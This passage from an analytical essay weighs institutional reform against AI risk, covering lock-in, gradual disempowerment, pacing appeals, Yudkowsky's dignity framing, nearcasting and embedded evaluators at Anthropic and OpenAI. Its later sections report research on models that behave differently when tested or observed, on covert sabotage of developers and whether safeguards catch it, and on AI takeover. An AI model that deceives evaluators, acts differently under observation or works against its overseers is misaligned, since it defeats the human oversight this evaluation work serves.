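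Another critic of Casper's essay argued that the struggle will end fairly soon. Greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems, the critic reasoned, so AI systems far more capable than people would make today's institutional difficulties obsolete. If people fail to control those systems, they will have no more decisions to make. In either case, the critic concluded, the decisive period will last at most a few decades. Casper replied that the disagreement is about whether ordinary human institutions must eventually lose control. Casper doubts this, and warned that people who believe it could use it to justify harmful actions.

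The critic is probably right that much better advice would settle many disputes. But intelligence alone does not determine whose interests a settlement serves, and a government with brilliant advisers may still want to break a promise. The value of reform also depends heavily on how long the decisive period lasts. A reform that takes ten years and starts on the first day will be in force for half of a twenty-year period but will miss a three-year period entirely.

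### Lock-in

The end of a decisive period would matter most if it left institutions that nobody could change afterwards. Institutions have always drifted until now, because officials have aims of their own, new generations replace old ones, and rivals overthrow governments. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could remove these causes of change:

1. AI systems could store a detailed record of an institution's values, with error correction and copies in many places.
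2. AI workers who shared those values could carry out every task that now needs people.
3. In a new situation, the institution could consult a fresh copy of one of its original AI systems, so that experience would not gradually change its values.
4. If the institution had overwhelming economic and military power, it could watch for potential challengers and stop them.

If most of the world's powers agreed to create such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years. This claim is about what would be feasible, and it assumes that developers have solved alignment. Few people may want to bind the future so tightly. But *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that values might settle without much deliberate effort, for instance if people stopped dying of old age and no new technology disrupted society.

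Lock-in would make the quality of institutions at the time it happened far more important. Suppose a constitution has a flaw that later generations would normally repair after fifty years. If lock-in preserved the flaw for a million years, it would last 20,000 times as long. Removing it would therefore be enormously valuable, but only if the reform came before lock-in.

The raised stakes strengthen the case for reforms that keep later correction possible. A world permanently committed to deciding things democratically could still change course on most questions, while one permanently committed to revering a particular religion could not. If lock-in is possible, Barrett's ideal of institutions that are good at improving themselves therefore matters more than any single policy. The stakes do not favour institutional reform over alignment research, since an AI takeover would put the same long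 future at risk.

A milder version of the argument is that AI could widen existing differences between institutions even without a permanent freeze. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) borrows an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30–50% of Europe's people, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there, while feudalism weakened in the West. The plague had turned a modest difference between institutions into a large one. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to have a similar effect, especially if it improves fast and stays concentrated in a few countries.

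This supports improving institutions before the shock, though it gives limited help in choosing how. Historians can now see that the power of the eastern lords was decisive, but a reformer in 1340 would have had many other differences to worry about. Nagar and Eaves put most weight on governments understanding what the latest AI can do. That advice is specific, and it is useful however quickly AI develops.

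### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a way for people to lose control of the future even if every AI system does what its owner wants and none tries to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because companies need people as workers and customers, and states need their taxes. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

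AI could weaken this dependence gradually, through decisions that each seem sensible. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to a firm that lets AI decide faster. As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what citizens want. People might try to protect their position through politics, but companies that gained from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could go unnoticed for a long time, because the economy might grow quickly and people might even become richer while their share of influence fell.

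If this argument is right, aligning individual systems is not enough, which directly contradicts the technical picture. A gradual process would also give slow reforms more time to take effect. Reformers would still do better to start early, because new protections would be harder to win once people have lost the economic power to demand them.

The scenario is also a problem for general reform. A better voting method makes decisions reflect votes more accurately, but it does not give a government a reason to keep obeying voters it no longer needs. Reforms that secure people's income and legal powers regardless of the value of their work would address the problem more directly.

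It is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is. Pensioners have great political influence in many democracies despite doing little paid work, so people can keep power after they stop being economically necessary. But those democracies still depend on other people's labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Protests or a financial crisis might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, so a funder who accepts their argument has more reason to fund research than to back a particular reform.

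### AI developers ask governments to set the pace

In 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies publicly asked governments to help control the pace of AI development. In late July, more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They explained that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

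Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies might all prefer that everyone slow down rather than no one, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents' break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself against the new abilities. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

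Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives a similar account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He founded the company partly because he believed a careful developer could lead others to meet its standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He still believes good methods can spread this way without any law, but he also wants legislation. Anthropic has long advocated compulsory risk assessments, and Amodei's outline adds independent testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

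Amodei's own company shows how voluntary restraint can fall short of its chief executive's advice. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new advanced model helps to build its successors, but Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of 14 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). The company may lengthen the wait later, and it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

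These statements are good evidence that technical skill alone will not determine the outcome, because they come from people who understand the technical work and could lose money if development slowed. The evidence is imperfect because leading companies may also gain from rules that smaller rivals find costly. They ask almost entirely for targeted institutional work, such as setting up evaluators and developing ways to verify an agreement. Even a country with excellent courts and wise voters would need these tools to escape the dilemma.

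General competence matters more for whether governments respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slow lawmaking is a general problem, and fixing it would help with AI and much else. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". A public warning from inside the industry has therefore not been enough to make people act together, much as Soares predicted when he doubted that a frightening incident would make everyone respond sensibly.

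### Resilience as a defence

Besides slowing AI down, society can gain safety by becoming better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for this resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think neither aligning models nor restricting access can be enough. They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. An AI might design a drug in a week, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them.

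Their argument supports broad reform more strongly than the calls for pacing do. Resilience depends on hospitals, courts, regulators and many other bodies, and much of what makes them adaptable would also help in emergencies unrelated to AI. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, reach a similar view from the history of recent technologies. They argue that people find destructive uses of a technology before they find good ones, and that laws and social norms have to limit the harm in the meantime. They think modern society has lost much of its ability to do this, and give social media and engineered junk food as examples. The examples are plausible, but they do not establish that earlier societies coped better.

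Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that organisations change slowly, which both helps and hinders reformers. If organisations take years to adopt AI, institutions have longer to prepare than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest. But reform is also organisational change, so the habits and rules that delay the use of AI will delay reform too. AI companies can also move faster than the rest of society, so the most dangerous abilities may appear in a few laboratories long before hospitals and courts have adapted to ordinary AI.

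Resilience is most useful against harms that leave time to recover, such as a wave of cyberattacks or a sudden loss of jobs. Institutions can learn something from each shock about handling the next. Resilience would help least if Soares and Bensinger are right that one of the first rogue systems would defeat humanity, because nobody would get a second try.

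## The argument that dignity lies in preparing a sane civilisation

Some people expect the first dangerous AI to defeat humanity but still think it is worth behaving sensibly beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this on 1 April 2022, in a LessWrong post usually called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and suggested that people who could no longer aim at survival should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The title presented this as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague, later explained that the only jokes were the title and a closing answer about whether the post was an April Fools' joke.

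The post is mostly about AI research and hardly discusses courts or elections. It matters to institutional reformers because it gives a reason to do work that will probably fail. If building a saner society counts as dignified, people might have reason to attempt it even when AI will probably arrive first.

### How Yudkowsky measures dignity

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds in bits are log₂(p/(1 − p)), so each extra bit doubles the odds.

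A rise from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1/99 to 1/49. That multiplies them by 2.02, a gain of 1.01 bits. A rise from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by only 1.04, a gain of 0.06 bits.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10% to 11% | 1 | 0.15 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

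Yudkowsky describes a project that doubles humanity's chance "from 0% to 0%" as adding one bit. He is rounding to whole percentages, which would make the table's first row look the same. If the chance were exactly zero, the log-odds would be minus infinity and no project could add anything.

Choosing between probability and log-odds does not affect which of two projects is better. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so if both projects start from the same chance of survival, the one that leaves the higher chance also adds more bits. The unit does change how the work feels, because a gain that sounds like nothing as a thousandth of a percentage point can sound like progress when described as a whole bit.

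The unit also hides how much is at stake, because the same small gain in bits adds about 25 times as much probability when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 1%. Yudkowsky's behaviour fits this. He writes that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he put humanity's chances at around 50%, and that he now tries a little less hard.

His examples rank ways humanity might die by how dignified they are. Humanity does worst if it builds the system that kills it without anyone noticing the danger. It does slightly better if researchers try to read the system's intentions but fail because the technology has changed too fast for their tools. It does better again if they detect a possible deception and warn the managers, who go ahead anyway for reasons that seem sensible at the time. It does better still if the leading companies hold back and a less careful one causes the disaster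 about a year later.

### Dath ilan and its response to AI

Yudkowsky's picture of a sane civilisation is dath ilan, a fictional parallel Earth. He introduced it in an earlier April Fools' post, pretending to be an ordinary person from that world, and has since used it in several long stories. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes a society with roughly Earth's technology but far better coordination. Children learn rationality at school. A single world government taxes land but not income, and the Keepers, a group with much more rigorous training in reasoning, act as a counterweight to it. Citizens rehearse an alien invasion at one annual festival and hold another about overthrowing the government. They also make heavy use of prediction markets, according to Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*.

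This civilisation has some experience handling dangerous ideas. The woman who first thought of nuclear weapons discussed them with the Keepers before she told the government.

In one of the stories, the highest Keeper meets nine senior legislators in secret and then asks 324 representatives to turn much of society's effort from thriving to surviving. The government would slow or halt several technologies and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smartest people would pretend to burn out or retire, then join a secret project. The Keeper does not give the representatives the full reasoning, because it might spread. Elsewhere in the stories, prediction markets put a 97% chance on the civilisation eventually reviving the people it froze at death. Yudkowsky has confirmed that he thinks such a world would solve alignment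 about that often.

Since Yudkowsky chose how the story goes, the 97% is evidence only of what he believes. Dath ilan also has advantages that no reform could soon give Earth. It has no rival governments to race, and its average intelligence is equivalent to an IQ of 143, after generations of subsidies for what Yudkowsky and Ravid call "heritage optimization". So the stories can't show how much prediction markets or better schools would help by themselves.

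They do show what he thinks sanity involves. Nearly all of dath ilan's measures on AI, such as the halts and the secret project, are specific to dangerous technology. General competence makes these measures possible, because the representatives trust the Keepers enough to consider a plan they cannot fully inspect. On Earth, the same secrecy and surveillance would suit a tyrant just as well. They would also remove much of the outside criticism that Barrett relies on when he asks societies to try reforms and correct their mistakes.

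The narrator of the original April Fools' post, who has woken up on Earth, faces a choice much like a reformer's. He decides that his purpose must be to deal with AI, so he doesn't try to recreate the rest of dath ilan's civilisation. But he finds so little support for work on AI that he first has to start Earth on a "200-year road" towards its own order of trained reasoners. Even if the median wait for advanced AI were 24 years, with a constant yearly chance of arrival, a 200-year project would have only about a 0.3% chance of finishing first. Its early stages were more useful, as Yudkowsky's real essays on rationality drew people into AI safety within a few years.

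### A reconstruction of the argument

Some admirers treat dath ilan as a goal and not just a setting for fiction. Yudkowsky and Ravid list an essay whose title is "Until we Build dath ilan". The argument that people should prepare such a civilisation even if AI comes first appears below as a reconstruction, assembled from the dignity post, the stories and the practical work of sympathetic reformers:

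1. Humanity can meet advanced AI in a better or worse way, even if it will probably fail.
2. A sane civilisation would recognise the danger, make a serious effort against it and be honest about its chances.
3. Better institutions and habits of reasoning would bring humanity closer to behaving like that.
4. People therefore have a reason to build them even if advanced AI will probably arrive before they are finished.

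The conclusion does not follow without an explanation of why one way of meeting AI is better than another. Preparation may raise the odds of survival, or it may leave people better placed to use unexpected good luck. Or there may be worth in acting as a sane civilisation would, even if the effort fails completely. Yudkowsky's post gives some support to each reading, but they lead to different advice. Imagining that the world will certainly end in five years helps to separate them.

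### Preparation as a way to raise the odds

If dignity means only log-odds of survival, preparing a saner civilisation is dignified only when it makes survival more likely. In the five-year case, the chance of survival is zero whatever anyone does, so neither a new voting system nor a breakthrough in alignment would add any dignity.

Suppose, as a milder case, that advanced AI will certainly arrive in five years but the outcome is still open. Only reforms that bring some benefit within those five years could then earn any dignity, so on this reading the appeal to dignity does not answer the objection about timing.

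The reading also requires a reason to think that institutions affect the odds. Soares offers one, arguing that many of the ways humanity could fail stem from its general level of competence. Yudkowsky, however, writes that the problem is not primarily social or political, because if two careful companies stopped, a third would build the system anyway. That third company is also a problem for governments, as in Karnofsky's deployment problem, but stopping it requires measures aimed at AI more than general reform.

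### Preparation for unexpected luck

Yudkowsky concedes that he may be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes the problem easier. If so, he writes, humanity's ability to use the opportunity will depend greatly on how much dignity it was already on course to die with. He adds that surprises are more likely to make a hard problem harder than easier.

After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI was pleasantly surprised to see policymakers begin to discuss the danger of extinction from AI much more seriously. It came to think that governments might pass meaningful regulations, and in 2023 it made policy one of its main objectives. It could do so quickly because it already had people who had thought about the danger for years.

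If the five-year deadline is certain, there is no lucky outcome to prepare for, and this reading fails the test just as the previous one did. It passes if someone feels certain but could be wrong. Suppose a person is 99% sure that the world will end in five years whatever anyone does. In the remaining 1% of cases, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving, and preparation would raise this to 40%. The overall chance then rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, a gain of 0.42 bits that comes entirely from the cases in which the person is wrong.

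What people should prepare depends on the kind of luck they get. If current methods stall and advanced AI takes another thirty years, even slow reforms could mature. If alignment turns out to be easier than expected, people will need to recognise the solution and get developers to use it almost at once, and a half-finished voting reform would be little help. An alarming but survivable accident would favour proposals that legislators can adopt immediately.

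Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers AI closely, gave an example of this last kind in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. He thought there was almost no chance that everyone would agree to pause AI development within six months. He still wanted people to campaign for a pause, so that the idea would be familiar and the mechanisms worked out if opinion changed by, say, 2034.

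Preparing for luck can become wishful thinking, and Yudkowsky spends much of the post warning against this. Someone with a doubtful plan may argue that everyone is dead anyway if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. People seldom stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.16% chance of existing. Yudkowsky thinks the people who survive will be the ones who kept looking at their real situation and were ready when it improved.

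Someone working on slow reforms can respect this warning. They can reasonably plan for the possibility that AI takes thirty years to arrive, as long as they give it its actual probability, which competent forecasters do not put at zero. The planning becomes wishful thinking if they start to expect a long delay because the reform would be useless without one.

### Whether sane conduct has worth even in failure

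Parts of the dignity post suggest that a serious attempt to survive has value even if it fails. Yudkowsky writes that such an attempt would be "a better look on our tombstone". He also thinks it would be sadder to die without knowing whether an honest effort might have been enough. This is the only reading that gives any reason to act if the world will certainly end in five years. Yudkowsky might not accept it as a separate reading, because he later defines dignity by the odds of survival.

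Philosophers have described values of this kind. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick argued that an action can have "symbolic utility", which comes from what the action stands for and not from what it causes. For example, people may value a minimum wage law because it symbolises helping the poor, whether or not it succeeds in helping them. Nozick proposed that a rational person should judge an action by a weighted sum:

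decision value = (Wc × CEU) + (We × EEU) + (Ws × SU)

CEU, or causal expected utility, is the value of what the action is likely to cause. EEU, or evidential expected utility, is the value of what the action gives one reason to expect, even if the action would not cause it. SU is symbolic utility, and the three W terms are the weights the person gives to each.

In the five-year case, no reform changes the ending, so the first term counts only the good a reform does beforehand. Symbolic utility may then decide the matter. Nozick also thought symbolic utility need not follow the usual rule of multiplying a value by its probability, so an attempt with a tiny chance of success might express as much as one that will probably succeed.

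His formula doesn't determine how large the symbolic weight should be, which is the hardest question. The minimum wage example also shows the danger of giving weight to symbols, since supporters might keep defending such a law for what it symbolised even if it made some poor people unemployed. Similarly, reformers who value prediction markets as a sign of sanity could overlook evidence that officials ignore the markets.

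In "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979), Thomas Hill asked why someone should denounce a grave injustice, such as the crimes of Nazi Germany, when the protest will not stop it. He answered that people can have good reason to dissociate themselves from a wrong others are committing, especially when silence would make them part of it. Not every protest is admirable, however, because it may endanger other people or merely make the protester feel superior.

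Hill's argument fits an engineer who resigns from an AI company and explains publicly that the company is being reckless, but it fits most institutional reform poorly. Someone who designs a better ballot has not refused to take part in anything, and few people would see the ballot as a protest against AI.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) raises a deeper difficulty. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many projects, such as cancer research, whose benefits may lie decades ahead, would seem much less worthwhile to them. He concludes that much of what gives people's activities a point depends on the survival of later generations they will never meet.

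Preparing a civilisation depends on later generations even more than cancer research does. If the world is certain to end in five years, a constitutional convention whose work takes effect in ten has nothing to prepare for. Assuming certain doom was supposed to isolate the worth of preparation, but it also removes most of what makes the work preparation.

The philosopher Susan Wolf, in a reply printed in the same book, is less sure that people facing doomsday ought to lose heart. Humanity will die out eventually, and most people do not think this makes their work pointless. She suggests that if a distant end does not destroy the value of what they do now, perhaps a near one need not either. Her point is persuasive for activities that are already valuable while people are doing them. For example, a defendant who gets a fair trial this year has been treated fairly, whatever happens to the court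 later.

Sane conduct can therefore have worth in the five-year case, but its worth will lie mostly in acting sanely now, by telling the truth about the danger, running honest courts and treating each other decently. This gives people little reason to begin a reform that only their grandchildren could have used.

### Objections about outcomes and motivation

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will reject symbolic value. If the world will end in five years, money for a symbolic reform could instead buy malaria treatment that lets some children live through most of those years. This is a strong objection to spending charitable money on symbols, but a weaker one to people spending their own evenings on a hopeless cause because they want to have tried.

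It also does not affect most of what Yudkowsky recommends, because he defends honest and decent behaviour by its results. He argues that if well-meaning people lie to keep the public calm, nobody will have a reason to believe them when an opportunity appears and they need others to act. He thinks people who expect to fail have even less reason to break their ethical rules, since they would give up their principles without saving anyone.

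Other readers accepted the goal but disliked the mood. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* agrees, for the sake of argument, that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". It proposes playing to your outs instead. In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win, and a player with one out left should play in whatever way wins if that card comes. The metaphor leads to much the same plans as preparing for luck. It also carries the risk that Yudkowsky warned about, because a card player knows that the out is still in the deck, while someone hoping for a breakthrough in alignment doesn't know whether one is possible.

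*miri s death with dignity but in 80 seconds* offers a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's wording. People desperate for survival may make poor predictions and talk themselves into silly decisions. Aiming for dignity distorts their plans less, but they may also try less hard.

In the comments on the original post, one reader said that adopting the goal would amount to giving up, and another said that the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment. Bensinger advised trying different attitudes and keeping whichever one works. That seems right for individuals, but it gives a movement little reason to adopt "dying with dignity" as a public message. Legislators who hear that failure is almost certain may see no point in passing a law.

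### Whether log-odds favour direct work on AI

Yudkowsky's measure may also count against general reform. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival. A project on AI safety would raise this to 1.1%, which is worth 0.14 bits. A general reform would raise it to 2% if it matured before advanced AI arrived, but there is only a 5% chance of that. On average, the reform would therefore raise humanity's chance to 1.05%, which is worth 0.07 bits. The reform is the more dignified choice only if its chance of maturing in time exceeds 10%.

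The objection applies even to people who care more about acting sanely than about the odds. A sane civilisation that expected advanced AI in five years would probably not spend those years reforming its voting system. Dath ilan moved a fifth of its brightest people to a secret project, and the planet that Yudkowsky presents as dignified in the post assigns thousands of its most brilliant young people to alignment. When time is short, people who share a sane civilisation's priorities would put work on AI ahead of copying its institutions.

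Defenders of general reform can reply that careless use of log-odds makes direct work look better than it is. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two views, one that puts humanity's chance of survival at 1% and one that puts it at 50%. An emergency project would raise the chance from 1% to 2% if the pessimistic view is right, and do nothing otherwise. A reform would raise it from 50% to 55% if the hopeful view, on which people have more time, is right, and do nothing otherwise.

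| | Emergency project | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival on the pessimistic view | 1% to 2% | Stays at 1% |
| Chance of survival on the hopeful view | Stays at 50% | 50% to 55% |
| Average gain in bits across the two views | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Overall chance of survival | 25.5% to 26% | 25.5% to 28% |

The emergency project scores much higher if the funder averages bits across the two views, but the reform adds five times as much to the overall chance of survival. The funder should therefore calculate the overall chance first and convert it into bits afterwards, if at all. Averaging bits gives too much weight to scenarios in which almost nothing helps.

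A second reply is that even a sane civilisation would not put everyone on the same task. It would still need people to run hospitals and ports, and some people would be better at that work than at AI alignment.

### Balsa Research

Mowshowitz has acted on something like this division of labour. He fears that AI could destroy humanity and writes about it often, yet in September 2022 he announced a think tank, Balsa Research, that works on ordinary American policy. Its first target is the Jones Act, a 1920 law under which only ships that are American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed may carry goods between American ports. Balsa hopes to work on environmental reviews and housing later.

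Mowshowitz (2023) connects this work to AI in *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, where he writes that people should not lose sight of other chances to build a "better, saner world". He argues that such a world would be better equipped to handle AI and that its people would know they can do sensible things. According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, he also thinks that more prosperous and better-housed people may care more about dangers such as AI.

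Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in April 2024, gives a more practical reason for leaving AI policy alone. Several good organisations already work on it, Mowshowitz is in touch with many of them, and he thought another would only duplicate their efforts. Balsa therefore looks for nonpartisan reforms that would bring large gains with few losers and that nobody is pursuing properly. It commissions academic studies on questions that congressional staff are likely to ask, and intends to draft legislation. It prefers to start with problems so plainly solvable that failing to fix them is a visible sign of "civilizational inadequacy".

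Repealing the Jones Act would change one policy in one domain, so it is not meta-institutional work in itself. It would be a step towards a saner civilisation only if legislators or campaigners learned from it how to fix other things. Balsa hopes for this kind of momentum, but legislators who learn that they can change a shipping law may learn nothing about how to judge an AI company's safety claims. The link between prosperity and concern about AI is also speculative, since the United States is one of the world's richest countries and its companies are leading the AI race.

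Balsa fits Yudkowsky's idea of dignity best in its candour. It tells potential donors that the effort will probably fail, and that accepting this instead of inventing a fake win is part of why it might succeed. Its projects also depend less on when advanced AI arrives than most reforms people have proposed for the sake of AI. If Balsa is right about the Jones Act, repeal would make shipping cheaper for Hawaii and Puerto Rico within a few years, and their residents would benefit even if Congress never became wiser about AI.

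## Institutional work aimed at AI, and AI tools that could speed reform

Two options lie between general reform and technical research on AI safety. One is institutional work aimed at AI. The other is using AI to shorten the reform lag, which would also help general reforms.

### Working back from the largest risks

Karnofsky told Wagner that he would first find the measures that most reduce the largest risks, and then the institutional changes those measures need. One way to find such measures is nearcasting. In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) proposed answering strategic questions as though advanced AI were about to arrive in a world otherwise much like the present one. He did so because an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop may do harm under another, so advice meant to suit every possible future tends to be vague.

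His imaginary company, Magma, has good reason to think it can build such AI within about a year. It can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months to take extra precautions without a careless rival overtaking it. It trains its models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and it knows little about what goes on inside them. These details let people discuss what Magma should do with the extra months.

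The example also shows how a measure can lead to an institutional change that doesn't require a better voting system. Magma's model might behave well only when it predicts that people will notice, so somebody should examine its training and its behaviour inside the company as well as its answers in a final test. Magma's managers want to launch the model and may judge it too kindly, so outsiders should examine it too. They would need access, a right to publish their findings, and a board or government that will act on them.

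Karnofsky gives special attention to early arrival because people would then have little time to think once events began, so thinking now would be most useful. But he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. His scenario jumps from today's world to advanced AI very quickly, and he thinks the real transition will probably be more gradual. If so, rules written for one major launch may not suit a company that releases a slightly better model every few weeks.

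The Effective Institutions Project, which assessed Zürich's aid reform, now spends most of its resources on AI, according to Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, written around 2024. The project says AI has been a core focus since its founding in 2021, so the shift is mostly one of emphasis. The project expects companies and governments to settle many of the basic rules for AI within a few years.

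The project puts AI companies in touch with safety researchers, advises donors and commissions reports on particular institutions. It helped run a workshop for funders who planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI research and advocacy in 2024. It also researches how to improve the US National Security Council's capacity to respond to AI. A council better at noticing dangers from AI might also notice other dangers sooner, so targeted work can bring some of the wider benefits that general reformers want. Founders Pledge describes the project's activities but not any decisions they changed, so the project's effect is hard to judge.

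### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Until recently, evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- A misaligned model could do harm while its developer is still using it internally.
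- Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that a final test could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development.

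METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a precedent, a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In September, Amodei promised a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave the six team members equipment and office space but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access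 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over publication, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation.

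The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI show how the two companies' arrangements differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's own risk team has | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Apollo publishes two reports, but can use conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently |
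| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR can say whether they matter to its conclusions | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A critic told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

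According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. But the information a company most wants to protect may be what outsiders need to judge a risk. For example, details of how AI speeds up a company's research could show how dangerous the speed-up is and also help a competitor copy it.

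Delays in publishing assessors' findings could also matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less reassuring for a finding about the pace of AI research, since the time horizons that METR measures are doubling every few months.

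METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows that this kind of access can lead to a published study in under three months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They arrived in August and published in early November. If the chance of superintelligence within a year stayed at Christiano's one in three, a three-month project would have a 90% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrived.

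METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This suggests METR has some independence, although Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking all of the review's reasoning.

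Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last objection matters most because a bank that expels its supervisors faces legal consequences, while a company that ends a voluntary arrangement mainly risks bad publicity. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that such evaluations may achieve little if they don't influence the company's decisions.

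### What targeted work leaves to other institutions

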